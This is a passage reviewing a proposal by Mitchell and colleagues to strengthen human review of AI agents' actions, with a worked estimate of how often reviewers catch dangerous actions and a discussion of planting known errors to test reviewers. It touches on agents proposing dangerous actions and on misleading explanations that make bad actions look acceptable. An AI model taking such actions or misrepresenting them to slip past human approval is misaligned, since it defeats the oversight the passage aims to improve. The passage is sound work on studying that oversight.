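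Most methods for reducing the burden on people try to make each query easier, but Mitchell and colleagues want some queries to be harder. Before an important decision, the person would write down their own view without seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a prompt about what assumption their approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. They also suggest grouping related changes for review and having people regularly do the work without AI.

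Asking people for reasons makes each query more work to answer, so it makes sense only for a few queries. Suppose a developer spends 17 minutes a day on a hundred ten-second prompts and catches 14% of the dangerous actions, about the rate in Anthropic's study of testers. Suppose also that with two minutes to write down reasons, the developer would catch 60% of the dangerous actions they review, a figure invented for this example. The developer could answer eight such queries in about the same time. If the system picked the eight actions at random, the developer would catch only about 5% of all the dangerous ones. To do better than the quick prompts, the eight must include more than about 23% of the dangerous actions. If they include 80%, the developer catches 48%.

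Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions during a fast-moving task. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that people have to read them with the same tired attention, and that a wrong explanation can make a bad action look fine. A third objection is that better-aligned agents won't need oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on careless approvals could make agents worse.

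The first reply is less convincing for experienced users, who seem to be adapting, though it isn't clear how well. Mitchell and colleagues report no test of their proposals on people who supervise agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. People might also come to fill in a box for reasons as automatically as they click a yes button, by typing "looks fine" or having another AI system fill it in.

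A company could check for this with another of their suggestions: plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether people catch them. If people who have to give reasons catch no more errors than people who just click, the company should drop the requirement, since it only takes up people's time.
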